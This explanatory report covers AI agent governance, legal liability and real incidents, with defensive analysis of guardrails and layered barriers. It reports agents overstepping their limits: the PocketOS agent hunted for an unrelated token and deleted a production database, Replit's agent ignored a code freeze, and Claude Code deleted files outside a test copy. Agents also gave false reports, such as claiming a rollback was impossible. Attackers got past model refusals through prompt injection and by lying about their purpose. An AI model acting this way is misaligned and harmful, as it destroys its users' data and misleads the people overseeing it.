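No federal statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not create a mandatory licence. Just Security, a national security law journal, argues that the president could not have created one without Congress or an existing statute to rely on.

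Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) reports that the administration lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. In the meantime, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July.

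Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal publication Lawfare, and in the think tank's own *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step amounted to licensing, but that a developer that has watched the government switch off a competitor's product will treat a request as an order. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August and has not published it, so outsiders do not know which models it covers. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and proposes a law that would make restrictions temporary and require disclosure and access to the courts.

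The June order shows that a government can stop a model quickly without relying on the model to cooperate or waiting for its developer to agree. It was a poor safeguard in other respects. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the decision was made without formal testing or an agreed threshold. If the bookkeeping-software company had built its agent on Fable 5, the furniture maker's payments would have stopped overnight, and neither company could have prevented this by meeting a published standard. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the voluntary framework also leaves out open models. It therefore has the least effect on these models, which are the hardest to withdraw.

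#### State laws

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, manage risks and report critical incidents. New York and Illinois have their own laws on frontier models, and an American Enterprise Institute report of October 2026 compares the three. Such laws apply to companies that train the most powerful models, so they do not require the bookkeeping-software company, which only rents one, to test its payment tool.

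The state laws may not last in their present form. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would set federal rules for AI and temporarily override certain state laws. Companies would then have one set of rules instead of several, but the public would lose some protection if the federal rules were weaker.

### Rules written for agents

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed a federal law about agents themselves. Warner published a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes a bargain between platforms and the companies that provide agents. A large online platform would have to let a customer's chosen agent do whatever the customer could do there, on terms as good as those for the platform's own agent. In return, the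 provider would have to:

- register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and could remove it from the register;
- follow the user's instructions, protect the user's data and avoid foreseeable harm;
- put the user's interests before its own, and not use the data for advertising;
- keep records of the agent's actions in real time for auditors.

A summary of the June draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) lists failure to register, repeated fraud, and a customer's withdrawal of consent among the grounds on which a platform could refuse an agent, but does not list being a competitor. The bill addresses both sides of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, because agents would gain a right of access but would have to use it openly. However, it is written for agents that use a separate access point built for them, and does not deal with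 agents that control the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does.

The bill also does not determine who bears the cost of an agent's mistake, or when an agent can legally bind its user. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive booking than they expected. The cost could fall on the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider. Tech Policy Press adds that the bill's duties are based on the assumption that agents can understand a particular consumer's interests and that consumers can follow what their agents do, and it considers neither true.

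The bill would not cover the invoice agent because it concerns consumers' dealings with large platforms. It was still before a Senate committee when Davis Wright Tremaine wrote about it, and it will lapse in early January unless the outgoing Congress passes it.

Singapore has chosen a voluntary approach. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks before deploying it, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. Ignoring the framework is not itself illegal, but a large customer could write it into its contracts, and a court might treat it as evidence of what a careful company does. A company with no security department may also find a short official document more useful than a statute it would need a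 lawyer to read.

### Reporting failures

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

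Even a minor breach is a reason to tell the owner quickly, because the people who run a portal cannot close the gap, replace credentials or check whether anyone else has used the same route until they know about the breach. The Australian government lost about three months this way.

The American frontier laws would probably not have prevented the delay. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it defines such incidents largely by death, injury or catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A breach with minor effects is unlikely to qualify. Even if it did, the developer would report it to California's emergency services office, which would do little to help a health agency in Canberra.

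New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours to report an incident. The EU requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. These reports can help regulators notice a pattern across companies. Developers should tell the owner of the affected system before they report to regulators, even if they do not yet know why the agent misbehaved.

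It is difficult to decide which incidents must be reported. If the law covers only disasters, regulators will not learn of near misses, such as the message board that OpenAI's staff noticed weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. If it covers every error, they will receive a report each time an invoice agent pays a bill twice. One reasonable test would be whether an agent entered a system or bypassed a control without authority. This test would cover the Medicare breach but not the duplicate payment.

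If the reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, the company also has a reason not to look very hard. Anthropic found most of its own break-ins only when it searched old test records. The law therefore also needs to require companies to keep logs and search them. Otherwise, careless companies will report fewer incidents because they find fewer.

Companies publish some failures voluntarily. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counts 19 cases that OpenAI had made public by 16 October. Such disclosures are valuable, but the company chooses which cases to publish and when. Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require secure testing of advanced models before release, but incident reporting under the bill would be voluntary.

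Smaller firms mostly have to rely on privacy law and their contracts. If the invoice agent emailed a customer's address to a stranger, EU law would normally require the furniture maker to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the leak, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone at risk. But the bookkeeping-software company might see the problem first, and unless its contract requires it to report incidents, the furniture maker may hear about the leak from the customer instead. Davis Wright Tremaine advises firms to cover incident notification, security, logging and liability in their contracts with agent suppliers.

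### Who pays for a wrong payment?

Suppose a fraudster sends the invoice agent a forged email with new bank details for the timber supplier, and the agent pays $8,000 into that account. The owner had set no limit on the agent's bank credential. The fraudster is liable but has disappeared, and the furniture maker probably still owes the supplier for the timber. The owner now wants someone else to bear the loss.

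#### Agency law

The law binds a person or company to what its human agent does within the powers it has given the agent, or appears to have given. Software does not fit this rule neatly, because a legal agency relationship needs consent and shared understanding between two legal persons, and an AI system is not a legal person (*Operational Agency*, 2026). But statutes on electronic commerce recognise contracts that software forms (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026), so a deployer cannot assume that an AI agent's promises are void.

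*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a real case in which Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to get him into the event but had never agreed to a sponsorship.

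Yao suggests that courts use an agent's log to find the step where the agent departed from its authorised job. Employers already face a similar test. They are usually liable for mistakes employees make while doing their work, but not for harm done on what lawyers call a "frolic", when the employee was pursuing their own business.

By that test, the wrong payment looks like a mistake made while doing the assigned job, because the owner had told the agent to pay suppliers and it tried to pay one. The bank received a valid credential, so the owner would have trouble arguing that the payment had nothing to do with the firm. If the agent had started buying advertising instead, the owner could argue more convincingly that the product was at fault.

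#### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached that duty, and so caused a loss. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) identifies foreseeability as the main difficulty, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single instruction and its user cannot predict each of them.

Each published incident makes it harder to argue that the harm an agent caused was unforeseeable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that deployers now know, or ought to know, that agents sometimes exceed their instructions and take irreversible actions. Forged invoices are an old fraud, and prompt injection is a well-known weakness. A builder that let its agent accept new bank details from a forged email without confirmation would struggle to call the result unforeseeable, even if nobody could have predicted the email's exact wording.

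Yao proposes a standard for what a reasonable agent should do. A court would ask whether the developer had made it:

- check its actions against the limits on the job;
- be open about what it does not know;
- confirm important steps with the user;
- keep a log good enough for an investigation.

Under this standard, the furniture maker could point to the missing confirmation step. The builder could reply that the owner set no limit on the bank credential, and in many places a court could divide the loss between them. The outcome may depend on the log, which the builder probably holds, so the owner should secure a right to a copy before anything goes wrong.

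In the United States, courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses between businesses that have a contract, so the contract decides the matter. The bookkeeping-software company wrote that contract, and software contracts commonly limit the seller's liability to a sum such as the past year's fees. If the owner pays $600 a year, they could recover only $600 on a good claim for $8,000.

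#### Product liability

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by December 2026, applies this rule to software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that the directive covers defects that arise because a system kept learning after deployment. A court can also presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds technical evidence the court ordered it to produce. This matters for agents because the builder usually understands the product far better than the person harmed does.

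However, the directive would not help the furniture maker, because it does not cover a company's loss when money is sent to the wrong account. It compensates individuals for injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so someone might have a claim if an agent destroyed their family photographs. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive but announced its withdrawal in February 2025.

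American law is less settled. *Operational Agency* notes that courts have often refused to treat intangible software as a product, which leaves claimants to sue for negligence instead.

#### Claims against the developer

The forged email worked through prompt injection, a weakness of the model, so the owner might also blame the developer. The two have no contract, and the developer will say that the builder chose the tools and the owner chose the permissions. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) considers the gaps in liability especially serious for model developers. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two possible routes: product liability for a defective design, and unjust enrichment, under which a court can take away profits a company made unfairly at others' expense.

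Under California's AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability simply because the system acted autonomously. This helps the furniture maker only a little, because it still has to prove the rest of its case, including what the defendant did wrong.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes the more relaxed view that negligence and product liability already supply the basic legal tools. This is mostly right in the case of the wrong payment, because courts have long experience with forged invoices, careless suppliers and shared blame. The larger problem is cost, since an expert report on why a language model treated an email as genuine could cost more than the $8,000 at stake. If a thousand small firms each lose that amount and none of them sues, the builder has caused $8 million in losses and has little financial reason to add a confirmation step.

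#### Insurance

An insurer could solve part of this problem by paying small claims quickly and charging more for agents with weak controls. Some insurers are instead moving away from covering AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. A firm whose policy has such an exclusion is still liable, so without other cover it has to pay from its own funds. If it cannot pay, the injured party bears the loss.

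General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so the furniture maker's owner should also read its crime and cyber policies. Some of these policies cover fraud only if a false message deceives an employee. The invoice agent is not an employee, so an insurer might refuse a claim that it would have paid if the bookkeeper had made the same mistake.

### Should controls be mandatory?

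Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants Congress to regulate the most advanced developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but would have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

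Much of this would legally require Anthropic and its competitors to follow practices that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. That would ease the competitive pressure to cut back on safeguards and prevent a company from abandoning a practice when money is short.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford a large compliance department and a new competitor may not be able to. But a rule can benefit Anthropic without being bad for everyone else. Sacks's description would fit a law that lets the leading companies write the tests, but it would be hard to apply to one that exempts small developers and lets the government choose the evaluators.

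Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on society's ability to cope with failures. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They urge institutional reform and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience has a clear advantage over rules for developers because it works regardless of who made the agent. A supplier that confirms changes of address by phone is protected against a licensed agent, an open-weight model on a stranger's computer and a human fraudster.

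The two approaches are compatible, and the weight each deserves depends on the harm. A firm can recover from a mistaken $8,000 payment, so good banking practice and clear liability are probably enough. If a first failure could do irreparable damage, testing in advance is also necessary. Amodei's proposals are aimed at irreparable harms and would do little about recoverable ones.

Ordinary engineering has many mandatory rules, so agents can be an ordinary security problem and still warrant new law, though some people who see them that way disagree. Governments require electricians to follow wiring codes even though electricity is well understood, because the people who would die in a fire usually did not choose the electrician. The case for a rule is strongest where the people at risk cannot protect themselves and the remedy is well understood. Requiring banks to offer separate, limited credentials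 for agents would meet both conditions, and would help the furniture maker more than anything now proposed for frontier developers.

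## How does an agent's mistake become serious damage?

An agent's mistake becomes serious damage when the agent can reach something valuable, acts before anyone can intervene, and leaves nothing to restore from. The mistake may be ordinary. In April 2026, an agent doing a routine job deleted a small software company's live database in nine seconds. Any of several simple precautions would have prevented it.

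### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April it was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The fullest account of what happened comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*:

1. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it found that a credential did not match.
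2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It went looking for a credential that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, which hosted the database.
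4. It sent Railway a single request. The volume held the production database, which is the live one, and Railway's system deleted it immediately.
5. The volume's backups disappeared too. The newest copy that PocketOS could still find was three months old.

The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

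Railway restored all the deleted data within 30 minutes of Crane reaching its chief executive, as Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case it loses a data centre. The path the agent used had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable, according to Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

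A guardrail could have stopped the damage at every step:

| What happened | What would have stopped it | Who could have installed it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decided to delete a volume | An action check that blocks deletions or refers them to a person | Cursor or PocketOS |
| It found a token in an unrelated file | A sandbox containing only the files for the task, with tokens kept elsewhere | Cursor or PocketOS |
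| A token meant for domains could delete databases | A token that works only in staging, or only for domains | PocketOS, if Railway offered one; Railway, through its default settings |
| Railway's system deleted the volume immediately | A delay, or confirmation through a channel the agent cannot use | Railway |
| The backups disappeared with the volume | A recent copy under a separate login | PocketOS or Railway |
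| Recovery took until the end of the weekend | A rehearsed procedure, and someone on duty who knows it | Railway |

The two companies disagree about the third row. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be narrowed at all. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. As Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens mostly limit where a program can act, such as one project or one environment, and do little to limit what it can do there. A token for staging alone would have stopped this deletion, but one for managing domains in production might not have.

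Railway already had the delay in the fourth row, but only for volumes deleted through its website. It waited 48 hours before carrying out those deletions so that customers could change their minds. Requests sent directly by a program skipped the wait. Railway's staff knew this by 13 April, when a customer writing as antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, asked for help after deleting the wrong one of two volumes with the same kind of request. An employee answered that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only the website. Eleven days later, the agent also sent its deletion request directly.

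Railway has since extended the delay to requests from programs. This was probably the best single fix available, because it uses only two days of storage and nobody has to judge whether a request makes sense. But in a later thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data inside a live database asked Railway to recover it, as it had for PocketOS. Staff replied that the cases were very different because Railway's safeguards applied to deleting a whole volume. Railway now documents a way to restore a database to any moment in an archived period, using records in separate storage, but the customer must have switched it on beforehand.

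### The Replit deletion

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, a different agent had done much the same thing. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was nine days into building an app with an agent from Replit when it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters.

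The warnings were the only barrier between the agent and the live data. Lemkin had not realised that Replit at the time used one database for both development and live customers, so the agent's experiments with the app also ran on the real records.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described the rollback feature. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to that documentation, so its false answer may have been a confident guess rather than an attempt to deceive. Lemkin could easily have believed it and given up.

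Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", and within days the company began separating development databases from live ones. It also announced better rollbacks, access to the documentation for its agent, and a mode in which the agent can only discuss plans. According to Replit's current documentation:

- the agent cannot modify the production database, and reads it through a copy that nobody can write to;
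- changes to the structure of the database reach the live version only when the user publishes the app, after a warning about any that could remove data and with the user's approval;
- a user who removes a whole production database has seven days to ask for it back.

The separation did not reach everyone until June 2026, when Replit shut down the last databases shared between older apps and their copies. It also protects only the production database that Replit manages, and users can still connect an app to a database hosted elsewhere. SaaStr noted at the time that a true code freeze was still impossible to enforce.

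Railway and Replit both responded with limits that hold whatever the model does. Neither relied on a sterner warning to the agent.

### What makes a mistake worse

Broad access is the first reason these errors did serious damage. An agent that misunderstands its task can damage only what its credentials reach, which is the practical case for least privilege. PocketOS's agent was wrong about a staging problem and had a token for the whole account. If the token had covered only staging, the same bad decision would have taken someone an afternoon to fix.

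An agent can work so fast that it does serious damage before the user notices. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a case from September 2026 in which Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, although the user had told it to change only a test copy. It reached files outside the copy through a type of Windows link that makes one folder appear inside another. At that rate, a user who noticed and stopped the agent after 30 seconds would still have lost about 14,000 files.

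A fast agent can also build on its own mistake. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns that an agent may make one wrong decision and then make things worse by taking further actions based on it. If the invoice agent saves a wrong account number for the timber supplier on Monday, it will treat that number as correct on Tuesday.

How much of this damage is permanent depends on both the action and the system that receives the request. Deleting a volume was reversible through one of Railway's interfaces but not through another. The furniture maker's bank could similarly allow time to catch a mistake by holding the first payment to any new account for a day.

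A backup helps only if the agent cannot damage it along with the original. On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Baude recovered them because the storage service Dropbox keeps old versions of files, which Cross notes Claude could not reach. A Swedish television show seems to have fared worse in October. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* puts the loss at "hundreds of days" of production work, and the broadcaster postponed the premiere.

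An agent's false reports add to the harm because people use them to decide what to do next. They may respond late if the agent wrongly says it has fixed the problem, or not at all if it wrongly says nothing can be done. An agent's confession deserves the same caution. Crane's agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. This may well be accurate, but a language model will usually produce a plausible explanation when someone demands one. Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge the agent's account of what it had done. Checking the host's own logs or trying to restore the data would be more reliable than asking the agent more questions.

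### How far several imperfect barriers help

No barrier in the PocketOS table is perfect, so it is natural to use several. If they fail independently, the arithmetic is very favourable. Suppose that a company has three barriers and each lets through one dangerous mistake in ten. All three fail together on

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one mistake in 1,000. Out of 100 dangerous mistakes, the company should expect 0.1 to cause damage.

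Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose that one time in fifty, something disables all three barriers at once. The share of mistakes that gets through is then

c + (1 − c) × p³ = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

where c is the chance of the common cause and p is each barrier's failure rate the rest of the time. This is about one in fifty, so the company should now expect about two damaging failures in 100 mistakes instead of 0.1. The chance of at least one rises from about 10 per cent to 88 per cent. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the common cause, and making the three barriers better will hardly change it.

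Adding a fourth barrier that also fails one time in ten may or may not help:

| Barriers | Expected failures per 100 dangerous mistakes |
|---|---|
| Three, fully independent | 0.1 |
| Three, with a common cause one time in fifty | 2.1 |
| A fourth that the same cause also disables | 2.0 |
| A fourth that the cause does not affect | 0.2 |

Adding a mediocre barrier that fails for different reasons than the existing ones therefore helps far more here than adding another like them. These failure rates are invented, and nobody has measured them for PocketOS or Replit, but the conclusion holds whenever the common cause is much more likely than three separate failures at once.

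The PocketOS case contains at least three real common causes:

- **A shared credential.** One token opened staging, production and the backups. The separation between them looked like several barriers, but to anyone with the token it was none.
- **A way round.** Railway's website asked for confirmation and also delayed the deletion. The agent's direct request avoided both.
- **One model reading all the rules.** Cursor gave its agent general safety rules, and PocketOS had added its own for the project. Crane writes that "both safeguards failed simultaneously". They were two pieces of text that depended on the same model to follow them, so this is not very surprising.

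Using the same model as both agent and judge creates a similar weakness. A judge from another developer would probably make somewhat different mistakes, though models trained on similar material may still make many of the same ones.

The furniture maker could have this problem without any language model in its checks. Suppose the payment rule, the bank's approved list and the screen on which the bookkeeper approves payments all take the account number from the supplier file. A wrong account number in that file would then get past all three checks. Calling the supplier on a number from an old paper invoice is slow and somewhat unreliable, but an error in the file cannot affect it.

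An owner can find common causes of failure by going through each login, machine, file, model and person and asking how many barriers would fail if that one thing went wrong. This takes a small firm an hour or two and will probably do more good than buying another check.

### How often does this happen?

Nobody knows how often agents cause serious damage, because the available counts include accidents but not the number of times agents ran without one.

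The largest count, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* by the security company Cyera, examined more than 7,200 public reports and verified 344 cases of damage to organisations between September 2023 and May 2026. Of these, 188 involved no outside attacker, or about six accidents a month worldwide. That is surely an undercount, since most companies have no reason to announce that they deleted their own data. We know about the PocketOS and Replit incidents because the customers posted about them. Cyera sells a product for controlling agents, so it has a reason to present the problem as serious.

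Even a perfect count of accidents wouldn't give the accident rate without the number of jobs agents carried out. If they had carried out a million jobs in that period, 188 accidents would be one in about 5,300, compared with one in about 5.3 million for a billion jobs. These rates would justify very different precautions.

Incident databases can misstate how severe an incident was. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor with an AI-written summary, records "significant data loss" and the deletion of all backups. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, the date of the entry. The incident did cause an outage and a weekend of emergency work, but a researcher adding up losses from such entries would wrongly count the data as permanently lost.

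Surveys give much higher figures. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey by the analyst firm EMA. In a separate study by the Cloud Security Alliance and the vendor Token Security, 65 per cent of organisations said AI agents had caused at least one cybersecurity incident in the past year. Claw Times reports that these incidents exposed data in 61 per cent of cases and caused financial losses in 35 per cent. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports a similar result for Britain.

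Acting "out of scope" could mean deleting a database or opening an unnecessary file, and a vendor that sells agent security benefits from a broad definition. But the surveys and a low accident rate can both be right. If every firm ran 100,000 agent tasks a year, and each task had a one in 100,000 chance of causing an incident, a survey would find that about 63 per cent of firms had at least one incident that year. Damage from agents is therefore probably common per company and rare per task. The rate per task and the share of damage that is serious both remain uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

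### Don't people make the same mistakes?

People also delete the wrong database. The Railway customer who lost a volume on 13 April described the deletion as their own mistake, with the same result as the agent's. Fortune (2026) cites a survey by the security vendor Thales in which human error contributed to 28 per cent of data breaches. Amazon made a similar argument about its own outage. If the errors are the same, the remedies should be too, and a deletion delay would have protected both the Railway customer and PocketOS.

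I think this is right about the remedies and less convincing about the risk.

 

An employee who needs a credential for one job does not usually search unrelated files for a more powerful one and use it without asking. Abdelwahab says that people who realise they have made a mistake also tend to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going. Railway has an interest in blaming the agent, but the point is supported by how quickly companies can deploy many agents. A company can start twenty agents with the same weakness in a minute, much faster than it could hire twenty equally careless people.

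The surveys don't show whether agents or people are more careful. The Thales figure is a share of breaches and Cyera's is a count of incidents, so neither gives a rate of serious mistakes per task. An agent could easily be safer than a tired person on routine work but more dangerous when something unusual happens, such as a credential failing.

Better models should make fewer mistakes, and some evidence suggests they do. The newsletter PickBits (2026) reports an evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to leave flaws in its code unacknowledged. This is encouraging, particularly for false reports, but the evaluation does not measure how often a model deletes something it shouldn't. Crane was already using what he calls the best model the industry sold at the time.

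The effect on total damage depends on what else changes:

expected damage = N × m × g × L

where N is the number of tasks, m is the share with a dangerous mistake, g is the share of those that gets past the barriers, and L is the average loss from each. A model that makes a quarter as many mistakes cuts the damage to a quarter if nothing else changes. If the company responds by giving its agents ten times as much work, the damage rises to two and a half times what it was. It rises further if the company also trusts the better model with more valuable systems or drops the approval step.

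Model quality mostly affects m, which the deployer can control only by choosing a model. The deployer has much more control over g and L, and can work on them without waiting for the next model. For the furniture maker, the cheapest step is a nightly copy of its accounts and supplier records, kept under a login the invoice agent has never had. Someone should try restoring that copy every few months, because PocketOS learned how its backups worked only after it needed them.

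## How do weak controls help people who mean harm?

Criminals can exploit the same weak controls that let an agent's mistakes cause damage. A token limited to staging would have protected PocketOS's live database from both a misguided agent and a thief who found the file that held the token. But a criminal can choose which agent to use, and that choice largely determines which guardrails still apply.

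### Three routes to misuse

Suppose a fraudster wants the furniture maker to pay a bill that it doesn't owe. There are three ways to use an agent for this:

- **Misuse a hosted agent.** The fraudster subscribes to an agent that runs on a provider's machines and has it write to 500 small firms, posing as their suppliers.
- **Hijack someone else's agent.** The fraudster sends the furniture maker's invoice agent an email containing a prompt injection, or steals the agent's credential.
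- **Run an open-weight model.** The fraudster sends the same 500 letters using a model on their own computer, with no provider watching.

| Guardrail | Misused hosted agent | Hijacked agent | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Apply, but the customer can lie about the purpose | Apply, but the agent may mistake the attacker's text for its owner's wishes | Weak, because the user can alter or replace the model |
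| The provider's monitoring and power to close the account | Apply | Apply, but the account belongs to the victim | Vanish |
| Permissions, sandbox and human approval | Protect nobody else, because the wrongdoer controls them | Apply, and are the main protection | Protect nobody else, because the wrongdoer controls them |
| Logs | The provider has them | The owner and the provider may have them, under the owner's name | Only the wrongdoer has them |
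| The target's own defences | Apply | Apply | Apply |

When a customer misuses a hosted agent, the provider is usually the only other party that can see the agent at work. It can compare accounts, notice patterns that no single request would reveal, and cut the customer off. This is harder if it doesn't know who the customer is. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has found attackers using illegal resellers to get access to models. In these cases, the provider sees only the reseller's account, and a reseller who loses one account can try to open another.

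The deployer of a hijacked agent is honest and wants the guardrails to work. For such cases, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) recommends that a system that reads untrusted outside material, such as emails or vendors' invoices, be unable to make payments, change records or alter settings without a person's approval. For the invoice agent, the bookkeeper would have to approve every payment, which takes about 20 minutes a day. That seems reasonable for a small firm, provided the bookkeeper checks each payment against the order.

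Human approval inside the agent's software won't stop an attacker who steals the agent's credential and uses it directly, because the attacker bypasses the agent's model, instructions and action checks. A payment limit at the bank still works, because it applies to whoever holds the credential. The FBI warns that attackers are taking over accounts and tokens that belong to software, because the activity of these accounts and tokens blends into normal business.

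When someone misuses an open-weight model, no provider can stop them by closing their account. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said in November that the safeguards on older open models "are easy to overcome", as Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents.

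Taking down the agent software does not help much either. Artex, an open-source framework for testing a system's security with AI agents, came out in July 2026, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. It disappeared from GitHub on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026), which summarises a report by The Hacker News, gives a count of 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November. Of these, 7,596 (90 per cent) first appeared after the takedown. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, but the count shows that copies kept spreading after the original was removed.

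### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case of a customer misusing a hosted agent, in which a group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' systems that year. Anthropic assessed with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

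The agent did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from researching targets to preparing stolen data for removal, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). People chose the targets and made a few important decisions.

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and investigated for about ten days. It closed the attackers' accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The attackers had got past Claude's training partly by lying about the purpose of the work. Anthropic caught them through monitoring outside the model, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, Anthropic could not have monitored them.

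Outside experts questioned this account. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Companies that disclose an attack often publish technical traces of it so that others can search their own systems for them, but Anthropic had not. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he doubted attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work.

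Some of these doubts are now weaker. In 2026, agents broke into real organisations during tests, although nobody had asked them to attack those targets, so it is now hard to argue that they lack the ability. But this does not confirm Anthropic's percentage, which is also difficult to interpret. If an agent takes 900 small steps while a person makes 100 decisions, the agent has taken 90 per cent of the steps, but the person may still have made most of the decisions that mattered.

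If the percentage does measure labour, it has a striking consequence. When an agent does a share *a* of the work, one person has time for

1 / (1 − a)

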